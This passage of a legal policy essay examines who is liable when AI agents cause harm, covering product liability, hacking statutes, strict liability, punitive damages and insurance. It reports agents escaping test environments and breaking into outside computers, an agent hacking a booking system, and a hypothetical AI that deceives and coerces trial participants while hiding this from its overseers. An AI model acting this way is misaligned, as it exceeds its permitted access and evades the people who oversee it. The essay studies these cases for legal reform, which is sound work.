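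The ruling carries limited weight. On a motion to dismiss, as The Dispatch explains, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether she could win. Judge Conway did not find that the app was defective or that it caused Sewell's death, and other courts do not have to follow her. The parties reportedly agreed to settle in January 2026, which would mean that no jury decides those questions.

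Her distinction may nevertheless suit agents better than chatbots. A chatbot harms people mainly through what it tells them, so lawyers can dispute where the app's design ends and its expression begins. An agent that wipes a hard drive has not expressed anything to its victim. Developers could still argue that they provide a service rather than a product, because customers reach the agent over the internet.

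A claimant who gets past that argument must show that the design was defective, and states use two main tests. The consumer-expectations test, which Florida's Supreme Court favours, resembles the European standard and requires the product to be as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the court weighs the design's risks against its benefits, and in many states the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced foreseeable risks. California accepts either test, but its risk-utility test requires the manufacturer to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks.

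Elena would have a good case under the risk-utility test if the developer could cheaply have made the agent ask before deleting thousands of files, or keep them in a recycle bin for a month. If the fault lay in the model's training, she would find it harder to identify an alternative design for the clinic's agent, because her experts might have to show that different training would have produced a safer and equally useful model. The reference to foreseeable risks also brings back some of the arguments that a victim hopes to avoid by suing over a product.

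American product liability has gaps like those in Europe. It generally excludes purely financial losses, as negligence law does, so it would rarely help a company whose network an agent had broken into. It also usually applies only to businesses that sell or otherwise distribute products, so it is poorly suited to a research model that escaped from the laboratory without ever being released.

Congress could settle at least the question of whether AI is a product. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and create a federal claim against developers for defective design or inadequate warnings. Individuals, state attorneys general and the U.S. attorney general could sue. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

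## Can there be a crime if no human intended it?

A company that loses a product liability case pays compensation, but a criminal conviction can put people in prison. Prosecutors usually have to prove both a guilty act and a guilty state of mind, which lawyers call mens rea. That state of mind can be recklessness rather than intention, so there can be a crime that no human intended. Courts regularly imprison drivers who killed someone through recklessness, for example. Hacking usually does require intention, because the main American and British statutes apply only to people who meant to get into a computer.

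### Four states of mind

Suppose Ruth runs hacking tests for an AI developer, and one of her agents leaves its test environment and breaks into an outside company's computer. Criminal lawyers distinguish four states of mind she might have had. The definitions below roughly follow the Model Penal Code, a template many American states have drawn on, and English law is similar.

| State of mind | Meaning | What a prosecutor would have to prove about Ruth |
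|---|---|---|
| Intent | The result is the person's aim | She wanted the agent to enter the company's computer |
| Knowledge | The person is practically certain of the result | She was practically certain that it would |
| Recklessness | The person is aware of a serious risk and takes it without good reason | She realised that an agent might break out and ran the test anyway |
| Negligence | The person misses a serious risk that a reasonable person would have noticed | It never occurred to her, but it should have |

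Whether Ruth was reckless or negligent depends on what she realised, so her emails matter a great deal. If she had read a report about earlier escapes and told a colleague that she hoped this batch would behave, a jury could find her reckless. If nobody had told her about the escapes, she was at most negligent, and only a few crimes can be committed by negligence. She could also argue that the risk was justified because somebody has to measure what these systems can do.

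Knowledge is trickier when a company runs very many tests. Anthropic found six break-ins in 141,006 runs. If a developer repeated those tests with the same precautions, and every run carried the same independent risk, the probability of at least one break-in would be

1 − (1 − 6/141,006)^141,006 ≈ 99.8%

A court would probably treat the developer's figures as evidence of recklessness, even though they seem to show practical certainty. A construction firm that builds enough skyscrapers can also be almost certain that a worker will eventually die, but prosecutors do not charge it with knowingly killing him.

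### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), would require proof of intent, not just recklessness. Its central offence covers anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and thereby obtains information. Another offence covers a person who "recklessly causes damage", but only if she got into the computer intentionally. A victim that has lost at least $5,000 can sue under the same Act, as Dickinson Wright notes, but must prove the same intent. According to The Indian Express, several law firms have told clients that no court has yet considered how to find intent when a program, rather than a human, caused the intrusion.

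In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program to show how weak computer security was. It spread much faster than he had expected and crashed machines at universities and military sites. Morris argued that he had never meant to do any damage, but in *United States v. Morris* (1991) an appeals court upheld his conviction under an earlier version of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), because prosecutors only had to prove that he intended the unauthorised access.

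The case helps prosecutors less than it first seems to. Morris designed his program to enter computers he had no permission to use, though he didn't expect the damage it caused. Ruth told her agent to attack the computers in the test, which she was entitled to do, and she didn't expect it to enter any others.

Her position would change if she found out while the agent was still inside and let it carry on. In the English case *R v Miller* (1983), a squatter fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering, and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he chose to do nothing about a fire he had accidentally started. Prosecutors investigating a runaway agent would therefore want to know when staff first saw the logs. Staff who switched off the monitoring to avoid finding out might also be liable, since American courts can treat deliberate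 ignorance as knowledge.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Only one federal appeals court has applied the CFAA to AI agents, in a case where the agent did what its user wanted. In November 2025, Amazon sued to keep Perplexity's Comet browser assistant, which can shop for users, off its site. The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* reports that the trial court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before trial. The judge saw strong evidence that Perplexity had entered customers' password-protected accounts without Amazon's authorisation.

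On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, cancelled that order and sent the case back. The court thought Amazon was unlikely to win because it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers" (quoted in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026).

The judges paid close attention to how the assistant works. It takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to click. In a passage reproduced by the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), the court said that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" and relies on both the user and Perplexity. The Ninth Circuit had reached the opposite result in an earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains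 that a platform can withdraw a company's permission to enter even if users have willingly given that company their passwords. But Power Ventures had contacted Facebook from its own computers, while Comet works through the customer's browser.

The digital-rights group EFF, which filed a brief in the case, welcomed the decision, arguing that users, not Perplexity, operate the tool. The decision is limited, however. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the court ruled on the facts presented, and ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the court considered who had accessed Amazon's site rather than whether Perplexity had permission.

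In July, OpenAI set the task and ran the agents itself, with no outside user, so a court following the Ninth Circuit's reasoning might well find that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face's computers. That finding would not prove intent. A Comet user wants to visit Amazon, but apparently nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to visit Hugging Face. The Ninth Circuit read California's section 502, on which LASST relies, in the same way as the federal Act, but California's courts are free to disagree.

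The ruling could also leave a gap when people use agents for ordinary tasks. The Australian's agent, for example, allegedly hacked a booking system to get him into a full fitness class. If an American court extended the Perplexity reasoning to him, he would be the one who accessed the system, not the company that supplied the agent. But he only wanted a place in the class, so neither he nor the supplier would have committed the offence.

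### Looking for someone else's guilty mind

Criminal law can convict someone who did not personally carry out the act. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) recounts an old English case in which a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. Not knowing it was poisoned, she ate a little and gave the rest to their child, who died. Saunders was guilty of murder because he had used his wife as an "innocent agent".

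The same reasoning easily covers a user who tells an AI agent to rob a bank's customers, but it fails when the agent comes up with the crime. Krook imagines a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money". The agent then sets up a pyramid scheme and hires freelancers to run the meetings. The freelancers may be innocent agents, but unlike in Saunders's case, no human behind them intended a crime.

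Krook assesses the liability of a user, an AI agent, a developer and a hired human in each of five such scenarios. Only one of the 20 results is a clear conviction, that of the user who wanted the crime. Ten depend on what the person knew, intended or neglected, and the other nine are findings of no liability. The count somewhat overstates the liability gap, because five of those nine concern the AI agent itself, which no prosecutor could charge today.

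Prosecutors can also charge the company. American federal courts have long held a company guilty if an employee, even a junior one, commits a crime in the course of her job and at least partly for the company's benefit. But some human must have the required state of mind. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court let the jury add together what different employees knew. That could help prosecutors if one engineer knew that a test environment leaked and another knew that a new test was about to start. Their combined knowledge would show that the company knew of a danger, but not that it meant to enter anybody's computer, because neither engineer meant to.

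Krook prefers an Australian theory called "systems intentionality", under which a company's procedures reveal its state of mind. Judges in Australia's highest court drew on similar reasoning in *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024), where a college had dropped checks that protected unsuitable students from being enrolled and running up debts. A developer that switches off safeguards before a dangerous test seems fairly similar to the college. But the college case was civil, and a badly designed test is better evidence of recklessness than of a wish to hack.

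### How the UK compares

British prosecutors would face much the same problem with the break-in itself. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person is guilty only if she intends to gain access to a program or data and knows that the access is unauthorised. The intent does not have to concern a particular computer, so someone who sends an agent to break into whatever it can find is guilty even if she never learns whose computers it entered. But someone who expects the agent to stay within the test is not guilty. A later offence covers hacking that risks serious damage, such as loss of life. The defendant need only be reckless about the damage, but must still have known that the act was unauthorised.

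Convicting a large company has traditionally been harder in Britain than in America, because prosecutors had to prove that someone senior enough to count as the company's "controlling mind and will" had a guilty mind. Parliament relaxed this rule in 2023 for economic crimes such as fraud, so a senior manager's guilt can be enough.

Parliament has also created offences of failing to prevent a crime. Under the Bribery Act 2010, a company is guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win business for it, unless the company had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Similar offences now cover tax evasion and fraud. These offences seem well suited to AI agents because they punish poor supervision without requiring managers to have known anything, but they apply only if an associated person committed the underlying crime. An AI agent is not a person, so victims face the same obstacle as in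 vicarious liability. Parliament could remove it by making companies responsible for preventing an AI system from doing what would be a crime if a human did it deliberately.

Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, an organisation can be guilty over a death that no individual intended or even foresaw. It must have caused the death through a gross breach of a duty of care, and the way senior managers ran the organisation must have been a substantial part of that breach. If an escaped agent shut down a hospital's computers and a patient died, British prosecutors might find it easier to convict the developer of manslaughter than of hacking.

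### The Hawley–Murphy bill

At a US Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, said that hacking laws could be hard to use because their intent requirements were written for human perpetrators. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that he wanted Congress to make developers strictly liable. The next day, the hearing's chairman, Josh Hawley, and the Democrat Chris Murphy instead announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would change the state of mind that prosecutors have to prove.

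According to MeriTalk, the bill would apply parts of the CFAA to an operator who knowingly runs an AI agent that "recklessly causes" hacking damage or loss. Software cannot be reckless in the legal sense, so Hawley presumably means the operator's recklessness. He wrote in a newspaper article, quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, that users should be liable when they deploy agents "in a reckless way". On that reading, the fitness enthusiast would probably not be liable unless he had some warning of what his agent might do.

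Developers would face a stricter test. They would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that their agent was capable of hacking and they failed to build in reasonable safeguards. This resembles a British failure-to-prevent offence, except that no associate has to be guilty. "Reason to know" is close to negligence, which is a low threshold for a crime that, Murphy says, could send company heads to prison.

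A company that tests its models' hacking ability could hardly deny knowing about it, so most cases would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. OpenAI would have had difficulty showing that its safeguards in July were reasonable, because it had not applied its commercial guardrails to the tests. But the US Constitution forbids punishing people under criminal laws passed after the event, so prosecutors could not use the bill against anyone for that break-in.

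The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to stop operators and developers who commit, attempt or conspire to commit a CFAA offence. This would be more direct than using laws about business practices and public nuisance, as California and Florida have had to do.

Hawley's main argument at the hearing was that companies would pay more attention to training their agents if they knew they would be liable for the results. He also said they should not be able to call their products uncontrollable while avoiding the blame. Voluntary promises seem a weak substitute for liability. The day before the hearing, AI executives had signed safety commitments that President Trump called "morally binding". *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports Senator Richard Blumenthal's reply that companies could choose to stop being morally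 bound.

Most Republicans on the subcommittee worried more about falling behind China. RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) argues that heavy liability would discourage development, and compares the bill to making car manufacturers pay when robbers escape in their cars. The comparison suits an agent that a criminal has hijacked, but not what happened in July, when the agent acted on its own and no criminal was involved.

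Two other objections seem more serious. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told the hearing that agents often work too fast and do too much for people to supervise them in detail, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Juries would have to decide whether relying on this monitoring was reasonable in a field with few settled standards, and someone's freedom could depend on the answer. The threat of prison might also do more than California's lawsuit to discourage companies from disclosing their failures, and engineers from writing them down.

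The bill has made no reported progress, and on 9 November Dickinson Wright was still discussing what would happen "if it passes". Like the AI LEAD Act, it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress acts, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Murphy's party will then control both chambers, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, say it is unclear what form any AI legislation will take. The bill also has competitors. Grande (2026), in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, reports that on 7 October a House Democrat proposed making it easier for victims to sue developers, while the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate plan for catastrophic risks.

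### Dropping intent, or finding better evidence of fault

Krook would go further than the senators and create strict-liability crimes, for which prosecutors need not prove any state of mind. Users and people whom agents hire would be guilty when a commonly known risk came about. For example, if everybody knew that shopping agents sometimes steal passwords, someone who ran one would be responsible if it stole a password.

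Strict-liability crimes already exist, mainly for harms such as pollution. In *Alphacell v Woodward* (1972), the House of Lords upheld a paper company's conviction after its tanks overflowed into a river, although nobody had proved that the company knew about the overflow or had been careless. Strict liability is easier to accept when the defendant is a business that controls the tanks and the penalty is a fine. Krook's rule for common-knowledge risks would fall on users, who usually know least about the agent and can do least to change it. He proposes strict liability for developers too, but only for "systemic" risks that threaten whole societies or their infrastructure, which might not include a break-in at one company. Krook also concedes that a test based on known dangers would make foreseeability an issue again, since an agent may never have misbehaved before.

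*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes changing how courts examine evidence, without redefining crimes or making AI a legal person. Courts would treat how an AI system pursued its goal as a proxy for intent, what it predicted as a proxy for foresight, and its safety design as a proxy for the care taken. They would then draw a graph connecting the system's actions to the people who trained, adapted, deployed and used it, and use the graph to divide the blame among those people.

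In the Hugging Face break-in, the method would start with agents that sought a high score and sometimes described their own conduct as out of scope. The graph would then lead back to whoever set the scoring, reduced the safeguards and decided to resume testing after the earlier escapes. This helps an investigator focus on decisions that people could have made differently.

In criminal cases, the proxy for intent is the weakest part of the proposal. Even excellent evidence that an agent was determined to get into Hugging Face does not show that any human wanted it to, and a jury might confuse the two. Mukherjee and Chang apply their framework to car crashes, housing, hiring, policing and price-fixing, and most of those disputes can be decided without proof that anyone meant harm. In a hacking prosecution, their graph could help show that a manager was reckless, but recklessness would not be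 enough to convict her under the CFAA.

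## Should companies pay even when they were careful?

Civil courts have long made some people pay for accidents they neither intended nor carelessly caused. A contractor who blasts rock with every precaution must still pay if debris smashes a neighbour's roof. Weil thinks the law should treat developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, the same way. A victim would then have to prove that the developer's agent caused the harm, but would not have to show what a more careful company would have done.

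### Explosives and wild animals

Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability* reproduces the main American rules from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*. An activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not "of common usage". Anyone who carries on such an activity is strictly liable for the physical harm that results.

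The owner of a wild animal is also strictly liable for physical harm it causes. An animal is wild if it belongs to a kind that is not generally domesticated and is likely to injure someone unless restrained. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 461. Strict Liability for Injury Caused by Wild Animal* (2024), judges tell jurors that keepers are responsible "no matter how carefully they guard or restrain their animals". The harm must come from a dangerous tendency typical of the animal, as the Illinois Courts' *Animals* (2003) explains, so a visitor who trips over a sleeping tiger would probably have to prove negligence. A separate rule covers ordinary animals, such as dogs, when their owners know or have reason to know that the animals are unusually dangerous.

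Weil argued in July that frontier AI development should carry strict liability, as blasting and keeping tigers do, because a substantial risk remains after reasonable precautions. The Hugging Face intrusion happened even though OpenAI had a written specification forbidding such conduct, had trained its models to follow it and had isolated the test environment. But Weil was writing before OpenAI's August technical report, in which the company admitted that it had missed warnings and left guardrails unused. Those admissions help a negligence claim, but they make the intrusion a weaker example of a danger that care cannot remove.

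American judges have refused to impose strict liability on that ground. The Illinois Courts list several such refusals, including *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990), in which a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. The appeals court thought careful handling could prevent such leaks, so negligence law was enough. A developer could make the same argument about Anthropic's incidents, which Anthropic described as closer to operational failures.

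The condition about common usage is also uncertain. Shavell (2018) reports in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* that American courts have treated operating a dam, storing petroleum and displaying fireworks as common. Even an activity carried out by one company can count as common if it is pervasive in the community, as electricity supply is. Few companies train frontier models but many people use them, so the answer may depend on whether a court regards training or use as the activity. Testing an unreleased model's hacking ability with reduced safeguards is much easier to call uncommon than running ChatGPT. Shavell would abolish the condition because a dangerous activity does more damage when many people engage in it. He knows of no other country that applies the condition.

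Even a sympathetic court would face the limit to physical harm. An agent that shut down a hospital's ventilators could fall within these rules, but one that copied a company's files and set its work back a week probably would not. Hugging Face would therefore need a new statute, or a judge willing to extend the rules, to benefit from Weil's analogy. English law would not help it much either. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a mill owner had to pay when his reservoir burst into a neighbour's mine, although he was not at fault. English courts treat that rule as protection for land, which limits its use against an agent that leaves its test environment, even though that sounds like a similar escape.

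### How carefully, and how often

The economic argument for strict liability comes from *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980), which separates how carefully people do something risky from how much of it they do. Under the negligence rule, a driver who takes due care pays nothing to the pedestrians he hits, so he has a reason to drive carefully but no financial reason to consider the danger to pedestrians when he decides whether to make another trip. Strict liability gives him that reason, because each extra trip adds to the damages he can expect to pay.

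Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, puts this formally. Suppose a developer runs *z* tests, which bring it a benefit of *b(z)*. It spends *x* on precautions for each test, and *p(x)* is the probability that a test causes harm *h*. Society does best when the following is as large as possible:

b(z) − z[x + p(x)h]

A strictly liable developer pays for all the harm, so it maximises the same amount. Under the negligence rule, a developer that spends the legally required amount, *x\**, pays no damages and maximises only

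b(z) − zx\*

It keeps running tests until the last one is worth just *x\**, although that test really costs *x\** + *p(x\*)h*.

Suppose each hacking test has a 3 percent chance of releasing an agent that does $50 million of damage to outsiders, an expected loss of $1.5 million. Live monitoring costs $200,000 per test and reduces the chance to 1 percent. This cuts the expected loss by $1 million, so a careful developer pays for it. A second monitoring team would cost another $400,000 and reduce the chance to 0.5 percent, saving only $250,000, so the developer can reasonably do without it. The developer has taken every precaution that is worth its cost, but each test still imposes an expected loss of $500,000 on outsiders. The developer also learns less from each further test than from the one before.

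| Test | Value to developer | Cost of monitoring | Expected harm to outsiders | Negligence rule | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $2,000,000 | $200,000 | $500,000 | Run it | Run it |
| Second | $1,200,000 | $200,000 | $500,000 | Run it | Run it |
| Third | $600,000 | $200,000 | $500,000 | Run it | Cancel it |
| Fourth | $300,000 | $200,000 | $500,000 | Run it | Cancel it |

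The developer is equally careful under both rules, but it runs four tests under the negligence rule and two under strict liability. The third and fourth tests are worth $900,000 to the developer but cost $1.4 million, including outsiders' losses, so running them leaves society $500,000 worse off.

Strict liability also encourages precautions that a court would struggle to assess. Shavell gives the example of a construction firm with an ageing crane. Under the negligence rule, the firm might keep the crane because nobody could easily prove that it needed a new one. Under strict liability, it pays for any accident and so has a reason to replace the crane. For an AI developer, the equivalent might be spending another month improving a model's training. A judge can find out whether anyone was monitoring a test, but would find it hard to decide how much research into safer training was enough.

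### Harms too large for any company to pay

Holding a company liable does not work if it cannot pay. Suppose a developer and its insurer could pay at most $100 billion between them. The developer then has no more financial reason to prevent a $1 trillion catastrophe than a $100 billion one, since either would bankrupt it.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes making developers pay for such risks when a smaller accident reveals them. He imagines an AI system running a trial of a risky drug that cannot recruit enough participants honestly. The system deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from the humans in charge. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. A court also finds that deploying the system created a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion.

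Expected catastrophic harm: 0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Extra damages for each participant: $2 billion ÷ 100 = $20 million

The extra $20 million is punitive damages, which courts can award on top of compensation. The developer would pay $2.01 billion in total, mostly for a catastrophe that did not happen.

In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a general formula for one victim's punitive award, *S*:

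S = N × (C<sub>P</sub> ÷ C<sub>T</sub>) × (E<sub>P</sub> ÷ E<sub>A</sub>)

*N* is the expected harm that would be too large to compensate. *C<sub>P</sub>* is the victim's ordinary compensation, and *C<sub>T</sub>* is the total expected harm the company could pay for. *E<sub>P</sub>* measures how much the risk of catastrophe falls when precautions reduce the victim's kind of injury. It equals 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10 percent. *E<sub>A</sub>* is the average of *E<sub>P</sub>* across all the compensable harms. If the last fraction is 1, each participant in the drug trial receives $2 billion × ($100,000 ÷ $10 million), which is again $20 million.

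The shorter calculation is correct only if the smaller accident was certain to happen. If the trial had only a one in ten chance of going wrong, a $2 billion award would cost the developer $200 million on average, far less than the risk it had imposed on everyone else. The formula corrects for this because *C<sub>T</sub>* is an expected amount, so it falls to $1 million and each participant's award rises to $200 million. But the total is then $20 billion, which would bankrupt many companies.

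Somebody also has to estimate *N*. Weil suggests that testers could examine possible routes to a catastrophe and estimate whether the system could take each one and how likely it would be to do so. The jury would base its estimate on what a reasonable developer should have believed at the time. Weil accepts that this is difficult but replies that regulators must make similar estimates, at least implicitly, and usually before any system has failed.

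The law is a further obstacle, because courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. Weil says state courts or legislatures could drop that requirement. The size of the awards is probably harder to fix, because a state legislature cannot overrule the US Supreme Court's limit on them. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Court said that few awards above nine times compensation would satisfy the Constitution, and the participants' punitive damages are 200 times their compensation.

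Companies might also learn to prevent embarrassing small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. In an exchange in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes this danger and says it is why the formula must give heavy weight to *E<sub>P</sub>*. He also concedes that his method fails if a catastrophe is likely to come without a smaller accident first. The method also needs a victim who is willing to sue. Weil thought courts should consider punitive damages in cases like the July intrusion, but Hugging Face has not sued.

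### The case against strict liability

Many people worry that strict liability would slow innovation. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares AI to electricity, whose suppliers are not liable when customers misuse it, and predicts that any liability regime for frontier AI would become strict in practice. The comparison is reasonable when a criminal uses a chatbot. But the paper also accepts that a power company can be liable, often strictly, when its badly maintained lines start a fire. An agent breaking into a stranger's server unprompted seems more like that fire than like customer misuse.

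Weil replies that strict liability discourages only projects whose risks exceed their benefits, and that governments can subsidise AI development that benefits the public. But it is hard to direct subsidies to the right things. Suppose the third test in the example would also save outsiders $200,000 by revealing a weakness that the developer could fix. The test would then be worth running, but a strictly liable developer would still cancel it unless somebody paid for that benefit. However, cancelling could also cost the developer money, because it would be strictly liable for any harm the untested model later caused.

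Strict liability does not solve the problem of unclear causation. The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026), opposing a bill in that state, points out that one product may contain several models from different teams, and that a model's original developer can see little of how others use it. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes joint and several liability for highly capable, general and autonomous systems, which would let a victim recover full damages from any one of the responsible companies. This helps when several companies clearly contributed to the harm, but not when the connection is more distant. Weil agrees that no court could plausibly hold a laboratory liable for publishing a model that led a rival to rush to catch up, if the rival's system then hurt someone.

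Bankruptcy undermines negligence law as well as strict liability, because a company that cannot pay a judgment under one rule cannot pay a judgment of the same size under the other. Compulsory insurance would help under either rule.

Victims can sometimes protect themselves, for example by changing a leaked password. Under the *Restatement*, a victim's own carelessness reduces what she recovers even when the defendant is strictly liable, so she still has a reason to be careful. But Shavell showed that no rule based only on how careful the parties were can lead both sides to choose the right amount of activity. If drivers pay for accidents, careful pedestrians walk too much, and if pedestrians bear their own losses, careful drivers drive too much. Strict liability is therefore better when limiting the injurer's activity matters more than limiting the victim's. That seems true of hacking tests,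 because a developer can run fewer of them much more easily than a hospital can stay off the internet.

The argument for making careful developers pay is weaker when the people harmed are their customers. A business that knows an agent is risky can pay less for it, use it less or buy another, and Shavell found that liability rules matter little when customers understand the risks perfectly. Few customers understand them that well, but they still have a choice that strangers harmed by the agent lack.

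Gilrein (2026), writing for the technology industry group TechNet, argues that negligence strikes a better balance because it depends on whether the developer behaved reasonably. Calo told Axios that negligence law can still push companies towards stronger testing and controls, as it has in computer security. The 2026 incidents partly support this view, because ordinary precautions would probably have prevented several of the break-ins. Weil answers that negligence law requires only established safety practices, while AI developers need a reason to invent better ones. I find that persuasive for the most capable models, which nobody yet knows how to make reliably safe, but negligence may well be enough for an agent that handles a clinic's appointments.

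### Bills for and against

The Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026) would have put much of Weil's proposal into law. It would have made a developer liable if its AI system did something that would be negligent, intentionally wrongful or criminal in a human, and neither the user nor any company that modified the system had intended it or been careless. Courts would have presumed that the system had the necessary state of mind if a person behaving that way would probably have had it, unless the developer showed otherwise. The bill would thus have removed the main obstacle to treating a developer like an employer, which is that software cannot commit a tort.

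The developer's own care would be no defence, but the system's conduct would still matter. According to BillTrack50, an earlier version of the bill let developers escape liability by showing either that the AI had met the standard of care for a human doing the same job, or that there had been a "capabilities failure", in which the system performed worse than intended but not in a way that would count as negligence. Gilrein objected to the 2026 bill partly because someone who released an open model for research could be liable for a stranger's use of it. The bill seems not to have passed, since ungovr's *Rhode Island* (2026) reports that the state had no comprehensive law on AI behaviour as of mid-2026.

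The New York State Assembly's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) would apply to models that exceed a computing threshold and cost more than $100 million to train. According to BillTrack50, the bill was in committee in January 2026. It will lapse at the end of 2026 unless it passes. Both states' bills protect only people who were not using the system, which fits Shavell's distinction between strangers and customers.

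U.S. Senator Marsha Blackburn released a discussion draft of a bill in March 2026 that would allow negligence, strict-liability and warranty claims against AI developers. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) notes that the draft would also cover financial loss and psychological harm, which tort law often leaves out. Blackburn had not formally introduced the bill when the firm wrote about it.

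Other proposals would reduce liability. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes the bargain behind them, in which companies receive immunity in return for measures such as outside audits and public disclosures. In principle, companies protected from lawsuits will be more open about their failures. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their AI, if the developers publish technical documentation and have not been reckless. Congress has not passed it, and it too will lapse in early January. In California, SB 813 would originally have given developers certified by approved private bodies a defence against injury claims, but legislators did not pass it in 2025.

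These shields mainly concern what people do with AI. An agent that leaves a test environment has no doctor or customer directing it, so the RISE Act would not have protected OpenAI in July. *Keep the Future Human* proposes a more modest safe harbour, in which developers of provably safe and controllable systems would return to ordinary fault-based liability. That seems better for victims than immunity, because a developer would still have to pay for harm caused by its carelessness.

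A federal law could also block the state bills. A draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would, for three years, override state laws on how developers build AI models, but leave general consumer-protection and civil-rights laws in place. It is unclear whether it would override a liability law aimed specifically at developers. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the sponsors split the draft into separate bills, none of which had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte hoped for a vote in December. After the November elections, Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster than Congress.

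### What insurance can do

A legislature could require developers to carry insurance, as most places require drivers to. Weil wants the required coverage to increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. Developers would have to satisfy an insurer with their precautions before deploying a model, and a high premium would make them pay for a risk before anyone was hurt. After July, Weil added that the requirement should begin with internal use, and perhaps earlier, because most AI rules apply only once a model is released.

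Insurance works best when it covers many small, independent risks. A company that insures 10,000 drivers can predict fairly well how many will crash. If it insures 10,000 clinics that all use the same model, one flaw could produce 10,000 claims in a week. Insurers also have little experience to help them price the risk of an AI catastrophe.

Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, nuclear operators in the United States must buy insurance, and the law limits what they can owe after an accident. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a similar regime for catastrophes caused by frontier AI. The developer would be strictly liable up to a cap, and nobody else in the supply chain would be liable. Victims would know whom to sue, and insurers would not have to cover several companies for the same disaster. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) would limit such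 a regime to a narrow set of catastrophic accidents.

Weil opposes the nuclear model because losses above its liability ceiling fall on the public. He thinks a ceiling was more defensible for nuclear power because regulators know what rules make a reactor safe, while no such rules exist for advanced AI. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* replies that a company's wealth limits how much it can pay anyway. That is a good reply if the ceiling is about as high as the company could pay, but a lower ceiling would weaken the company's incentive to be careful. If only the developer had to pay, a hospital would also have less reason to avoid giving an agent far more access than it needs.

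Some insurers are withdrawing cover. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, and the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for some of its policies. Policies that do not mention AI may still cover it, but a company might find out only after an accident. Blycha, Myint and colleagues warn in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) that strict liability could discourage companies from using agents if they cannot insure against it. If cover were compulsory and insurers refused to sell it, only developers rich enough to insure themselves could continue. Weil accepts that the others would have to wait, but the requirement could leave even fewer companies in control of frontier AI.

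## What do fundamental rights require when a private company's AI breaches them?

Someone harmed by a company's AI may have a claim against the state as well as the company. Human rights treaties require states to protect people from harm by private parties, so a state that fails to supervise a dangerous company can breach a victim's rights even if no official harmed her.

### Why the claim is against the state

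A private company cannot breach the European Convention on Human Rights, because the Convention is a treaty between states. But the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg has long held that a state can breach it by failing to take steps to protect people within its jurisdiction. This duty to protect is called a positive obligation. It affects companies indirectly, because the state has to pass and enforce laws that they must obey.

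In *López Ostra v Spain* (1994), a privately owned plant for treating tannery waste had opened 12 metres from Gregoria López Ostra's home without the licence it needed, and its fumes made people ill. The court held that Spain had breached her right to respect for her home and private life because its authorities had failed to protect her. It did not treat the plant's pollution as Spain's own act.

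### Known threats and dangerous activities

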